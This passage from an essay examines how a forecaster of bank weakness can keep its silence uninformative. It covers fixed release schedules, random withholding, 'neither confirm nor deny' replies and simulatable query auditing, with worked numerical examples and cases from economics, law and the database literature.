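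Traders do anticipate central banks in this way. *Quantitative forward guidance through interest rate projections* (Hofmann and Xia, 2021) studied the central banks of New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States, which publish projections of their own interest rates. Market expectations moved before the published projections changed, then adjusted to the surprises, though not one for one. A comparison with market expectations just before publication therefore measures the response to the surprise but misses whatever traders had already guessed.

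A researcher could go back to an earlier date, before traders began to guess, but other news would then have more time to affect their expectations. She would also have to separate the bank's forecasts from its decisions, since traders would try to predict interest rates even if the bank published no projections. Taylor (2025) notes that central banks explain their intentions partly to affect expectations of future rates, so speeches and interviews may shape the consensus long before the projection appears.

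Even a perfectly measured market path does not determine a single projection. In *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?*, Galí (2010) constructs three projections for the same model economy with the same interest rate path. In one, the central bank keeps rates on the path through a series of surprise departures from its usual rule. In the other two, it follows different rules that produce the same path. The three projections give different figures for inflation and output because people's behaviour depends on how they expect the bank to respond to events as well as on the rates themselves. Galí recommends that central banks specify the rule behind their projections. Similarly, anyone who uses the consensus as a baseline has to specify both what people currently expect to happen and how they think the forecaster would respond to new information.

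## Publishing rules that make silence less informative

A forecaster that doesn't want its silence to influence anyone can look for a publication policy under which silence reveals nothing. This requires silence to be equally likely in every state, including states that differ only in how nervous other depositors are. Silence must also reveal nothing to people who already have some information, which is harder to achieve than making it uninformative on average.

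Suppose the forecaster is silent about 20% of the 100 weak banks and 20% of the 900 sound ones, so a depositor who hasn't read the newspapers learns nothing from its silence. The newspapers have printed rumours about 50 of the weak banks and 90 of the sound ones. The forecaster is silent about 15 of the weak banks with rumours and five of the weak banks without them. For sound banks, the rate is 20% with or without rumours. For a depositor who has read the newspapers, silence raises the probability that a bank with rumours is weak from 36% to 45%, and lowers the probability for a bank without rumours from 5.8% to 3.0%.

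### Fixed schedules

The simplest remedy is for the forecaster to give up its discretion over whether and when to publish. If it publishes a report on every bank at nine o'clock on the last day of the month, a depositor who finds no report on the 20th learns nothing from its absence, because no bank's report is out yet. After the last day, every bank has a report.

The US government releases its main economic statistics on this principle. In 1971, critics attacked the Nixon administration for how it characterised newly released unemployment figures. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, wrote release rules in response, as it recounts in *Statistical Policy Directive 4*, and tightened them in its *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985). Each agency must announce the date and time of all the coming year's releases in its last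 report of the current year, and keep to one or two fixed times of day. It may change a date only in "special, unforeseen circumstances", and must fully explain the change. Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* counts 36 statistics under these rules today and describes the fixed dates as protection from political interference. The statistics mostly describe the recent past rather than the future, but a fixed date would work the same way for forecasts.

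A reliable schedule makes a missed release date more revealing. Suppose that a monthly figure is bad one month in ten, and that breakdowns delay 1% of releases whatever the figure is. If investors suspect that the agency would also deliberately hold back 2% of bad figures, a delay raises the probability of a bad figure from 10% to 25%. If breakdowns delayed 20% of releases, a delay would raise it only to 10.7%. So an agency that almost never misses a date needs to avoid even a slight reputation for hiding bad figures.

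OMB also told agencies not to withhold information by setting "unnecessarily stringent accuracy requirements" for preliminary figures. Without that rule, an agency could regain its discretion by always claiming that its numbers weren't ready.

A fixed schedule forces the forecaster to publish even when publication does harm. In the bank example, if the forecaster publishes a correct report on every bank, every weak bank fails. To keep the option of staying silent, a forecaster needs a different kind of rule.

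### Hiding some forecasts at random

The forecaster could keep its discretion over what to publish but also withhold some forecasts at random, regardless of their content, without telling depositors which kind of silence they are seeing. This differs from oracle training, where AI researchers use random hiding to replace chosen silence altogether.

Take the original policy, under which the forecaster is silent about 5% of sound banks and 50% of weak ones. Now let a chance device first hide 20% of all 1,000 forecasts, 20 of them about weak banks and 180 about sound ones. The forecaster applies its usual policy to the other 800 and withholds 40 of the 80 about weak banks and 36 of the 720 about sound ones. In all, 276 banks have no report and 60 of them are weak, so the probability of weakness after silence is 21.7% instead of 52.6%. In general, if the device hides a share m of the forecasts,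 the probability is

(50 + 50m) / (95 + 905m).

The table applies the earlier rule for bank failures, and its counts are averages, rounded to whole banks.

| Forecasts hidden at random | Banks with a report | Probability of weakness after silence | Sound banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 905 | 52.6% | 12 |
| 10% | 815 | 29.6% | 19 |
| 20% | 724 | 21.7% | 23 |
| 50% | 453 | 13.7% | 32 |
| 100% | 0 | 10% | 45 |

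Randomly hiding the first 10% of forecasts lowers the probability that a bank with no published forecast is weak by more than hiding all the rest does. The effect keeps shrinking, and the device would have to hide about 80% of the forecasts to bring the probability down to 11%. Without the device, the forecaster is silent about weak banks 45 percentage points more often than about sound ones. Hiding a share m of forecasts at random shrinks this gap to 45 × (1 − m) points, so the probability stays above 10% unless the device hides everything.

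The last column shows that hiding reports hurts sound banks as a group. With 20% hidden, a sound bank without a report has a 10.9% risk of failure rather than 26.3%, but there are 216 such banks rather than 45. About twice as many sound banks fail in total, because some that a report would have saved no longer have one. Failures among weak banks fall by the same number, so total failures stay at 100.

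The forecaster could do better by withholding more reports only where too few are already withheld. If it withheld half of the reports on sound banks as well as half of those on weak ones, silence would leave the probability at exactly 10%, and 500 banks would still have a report. That compares with 453 when a device hides half of everything, and depositors would learn less from silence. But the forecaster has to look at each result before deciding whether to toss the coin, so this method can't be run by an outsider who doesn't know the results, as the device can.

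A theorem about whistleblowers sets a similar limit on mixing. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) considers an auditor who uses confidential reports to decide what to inspect, while the organisation under audit tries to work out from her choices who reported it. To protect whistleblowers, any single report may change the probability of any pattern of inspections by at most δ. The auditor could try to meet this requirement by sometimes following the reports and sometimes choosing at random, but the paper proves that this can never outperform purely random inspections by more than δ, so her benefit from the reports is limited by how much she is willing to reveal about them. If the bank forecaster had to keep the gap between its two rates of silence to five percentage points, the device would have to hide about 89% of its forecasts.

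### Neither confirming nor denying

A forecaster that answers journalists' questions can't rely on a publication schedule, because it doesn't choose when they ask. It can still decide in advance to give everyone the same non-answer.

The U.S. Supreme Court discussed such non-answers in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had publicly denied being in merger talks. Some judges had worried that saying "no comment" amounted to an admission. The Court accepted that this may be true if companies truthfully deny merger rumours when there are no talks and say "no comment" when there are, but pointed out that companies could adopt other policies. Suppose one in 20 of the companies that journalists ask about is in talks, and those in talks always say "no comment". If all the others deny the rumour, a company that says "no comment" is certainly in talks. If half of the others also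 say "no comment", the probability is 9.5%, and if all of them do, it stays at 5%.

British public bodies have developed the last policy furthest. They must normally tell anyone who asks whether they hold information, even if they won't release it, but in some cases they may "neither confirm nor deny" that they have it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells them in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information* that they can give this reply even when they hold nothing. One tribunal observed that the reply would otherwise amount to an admission that they held something.

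The Crown Prosecution Service, for example, neither confirms nor denies that it holds information about an extradition until the police have arrested the person. If it truthfully answered "no" whenever no request existed, a fugitive who got any other answer would know to leave the country. The policy keeps the few real requests secret, but it also means that the service refuses to reassure people who are not the subject of one.

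Responding consistently matters more than the wording of the response. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2017) describes a public body that tells someone it doesn't hold a document, then refuses to confirm or deny it the next time. The person may well conclude that the document now exists. A forecaster would make the same mistake if it told reporters in March that it had no forecast for a bank, then declined to comment in April.

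For the reply to hide whether a forecast exists, people must also be unsure whether it does. One tribunal noted that when a minister has already announced a decision, it would usually be "unreal" for the department responsible to neither confirm nor deny that it holds records about it. Readers of the dot plot were in much the same position in June 2026, because nobody doubted that Kevin Warsh had some view on interest rates.

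The policy can still be useful when there are rumours. Former police officers had already described the surveillance of a far-right party in a BBC documentary. The tribunal still allowed the police to neither confirm nor deny that they held files on the party, because official confirmation is better evidence than a television programme.

How much an answer reveals depends on how narrow the question is. The ICO gives the example of a financial regulator asked for all complaints about banks in the last six months. Confirming that it has some reveals little, but confirming that it has complaints about one branch from the last month could do damage. A forecaster could therefore answer broad questions, such as how many banks it considers weak, and refuse all questions about individual banks.

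Such refusals harm the public. Privacy International's *A Freedom of Information Case Study* (2018) describes the campaign group's requests for records about IMSI catchers, devices that identify nearby mobile phones, including the rules on how police may use them. Every body the group asked refused to confirm or deny holding any. These replies may have kept criminals from learning which forces owned the equipment, but they also kept the public from learning whether there were rules. The ICO warns public bodies against using the reply as a blanket response, and for many kinds of information they must first weigh the public interest in a plain answer. Bodies that use the reply inconsistently can also lose in court. According to the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, a tribunal rejected the reply from an English hospital trust that had confirmed holding several reviews of its management but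 would neither confirm nor deny holding one by the accountancy firm PwC, even though a trade journal had already written about that review.

### Refusals the questioner could have predicted

Database researchers have studied a more exact version of the problem. A hospital or statistics office may let people query its records for totals and averages while protecting every individual entry. A program called an auditor checks each new query and refuses it if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's entry. In *Denials leak information*, the journal version of a 2005 paper, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) showed that the refusals themselves can reveal protected entries.

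*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example of Nissim's that works just as well with banks. A regulator's database holds the losses of three banks, and no outsider is allowed to learn any one bank's exact loss.

1. An analyst asks for the total. The auditor answers £15 million, which doesn't determine any single loss.
2. She asks for the largest of the three losses, and the auditor refuses.
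3. She works out why. The largest loss can't be below £5 million, or the total would be less than £15 million. If it were, say, £7 million, she wouldn't know which bank had lost it, so the auditor would have answered.
4. The only dangerous answer is £5 million, because then all three banks must have lost exactly that. She now knows every figure in the database.

The auditor refused to answer in order to protect the figures, but the refusal revealed them because the decision to refuse depended on them. Kenthapadi and colleagues propose basing the decision only on what the questioner already has, which is her earlier questions, the answers to them and the new question. They call this simulatable auditing because she could simulate the auditor's decision herself without seeing the data.

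In the example, a simulatable auditor ignores the real losses and checks whether any three losses that add up to £15 million would make the second answer dangerous. Three losses of £5 million would, so it refuses. It would also refuse if the real losses were £2 million, £6 million and £7 million. The analyst could have predicted the refusal before she asked, so she learns nothing from it. But she also never gets the answer of £7 million, which would have been harmless.

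This approach can require too many refusals to be practical. Suppose every entry in a database is either 0 or 1. If the sum of two entries is 2, both must be 1, so a query for the sum of two entries could always reveal them. As Shmatikov points out, an auditor that refuses whenever an answer would expose any possible data must refuse every such query. If it checks the real entries to avoid this, its refusals can leak information again. A forecast that a bank is weak or sound also has two possible values, so a forecaster protecting weak banks this way must refuse questions about sound ones as well.

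Other approaches are less drastic. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor that takes into account everything each refusal reveals when making later decisions. This guards against questioners who combine a refusal with a later answer. It would come too late in the example with the three banks, where a single refusal caused all the harm. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* deals with leaks from related records, and aims for "full deniability" rather than merely preventing exact reconstruction of the protected data. A forecaster would face such leaks if it withheld a report on one bank and published a gloomy one on that bank's largest lender.

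A forecaster can base its silence on public information without revealing anything new. For example, it could refuse to comment on any bank that newspapers have linked to a rumour, and publish reports on all the rest. Depositors would know from the newspapers which banks it would leave out, so they would learn nothing from its silence about them, even if many of those banks were weak. But if it left out every bank that had lost a tenth of its deposits that week, and only the forecaster knew which banks those were, depositors could infer the withdrawals from its silence.

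### Whether people would believe the rule

These calculations assume that depositors know the rule and trust the forecaster to follow it. Some rules are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a report came out on time, and a questioner can apply a simulatable rule herself and compare the result with the refusal she got. But outsiders can't tell from a single missing report whether the forecaster withheld it deliberately or because a chance device required it.

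If the device randomly hides 20% of forecasts, a dishonest forecaster can therefore suppress any forecast and claim that the device hid it. The forecaster could remove this excuse by publishing an encrypted copy of every forecast and letting a public lottery decide which copies it must unlock. Outsiders could then confirm that it had unlocked the right ones. But this works only if the forecaster gives up all choice over which forecasts to withhold, and it doesn't prove that the encrypted forecasts were honest. A forecaster that wanted to avoid publishing a bad result could encrypt a milder one instead.

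A good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecaster is most tempted to break its rule when the news matters most. Suppose depositors think the forecaster is as likely to always keep its rule as to break it by staying silent whenever a large bank is about to fail. Both kinds of forecaster behave the same way in ordinary months, so a hundred such months leave the odds even. If a report on a large bank then goes missing, depositors who know that the device hides 20% of forecasts should consider silence three times as likely if the bank is about to fail as if it isn't. This is true even if the forecaster has always kept its rule, because depositors can't tell that from its record.

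A forecaster that never comments on individual banks may also be tempted to make an exception for good news. Suppose a false rumour starts a run on a sound bank. A short denial might save it. But the next time a rumour spreads and the forecaster declines to comment, depositors will remember the denial and ask why this bank didn't get one. Because the exception helps one bank immediately and harms another only later, even a well-meaning forecaster may find it hard to stay silent.

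Outsiders can make it harder for an agency to make exceptions to its publishing rules. Under the 1985 rules, an agency that wants an exception must apply to an official at OMB and show that it is necessary. The agency must also report every three years on how well it has kept to its schedule. One weakness is that the official works for the President, who receives the figures before the public does. The ICO advises public bodies to publish a policy explaining when they will neither confirm nor deny, partly so that they can defend a refusal if someone complains. Departing from the policy would make a refusal harder to defend, though a body that expects a scandal may accept that.

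### Knowing that the forecaster exists

Suppose the forecaster finds a rule that satisfies the condition exactly, and everyone is convinced that the forecaster will follow it. A depositor who gets no report still thinks there is a 10% chance that her bank is weak, as she would if nobody were forecasting. But she may behave differently than she would without a forecaster, because the rule only stops her from learning from the silence.

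Some people may react even to an uninformative silence, as participants in the second headline experiment did. A depositor who understands the rule may also worry that others don't, and withdraw her money before they withdraw theirs.

A publishing rule also cannot bring back the private research that the forecaster has crowded out. A fixed schedule can even give depositors a reason to wait that they would not have had without a forecaster. For example, a depositor who expects a report on the last day of the month may leave her money where it is until then.
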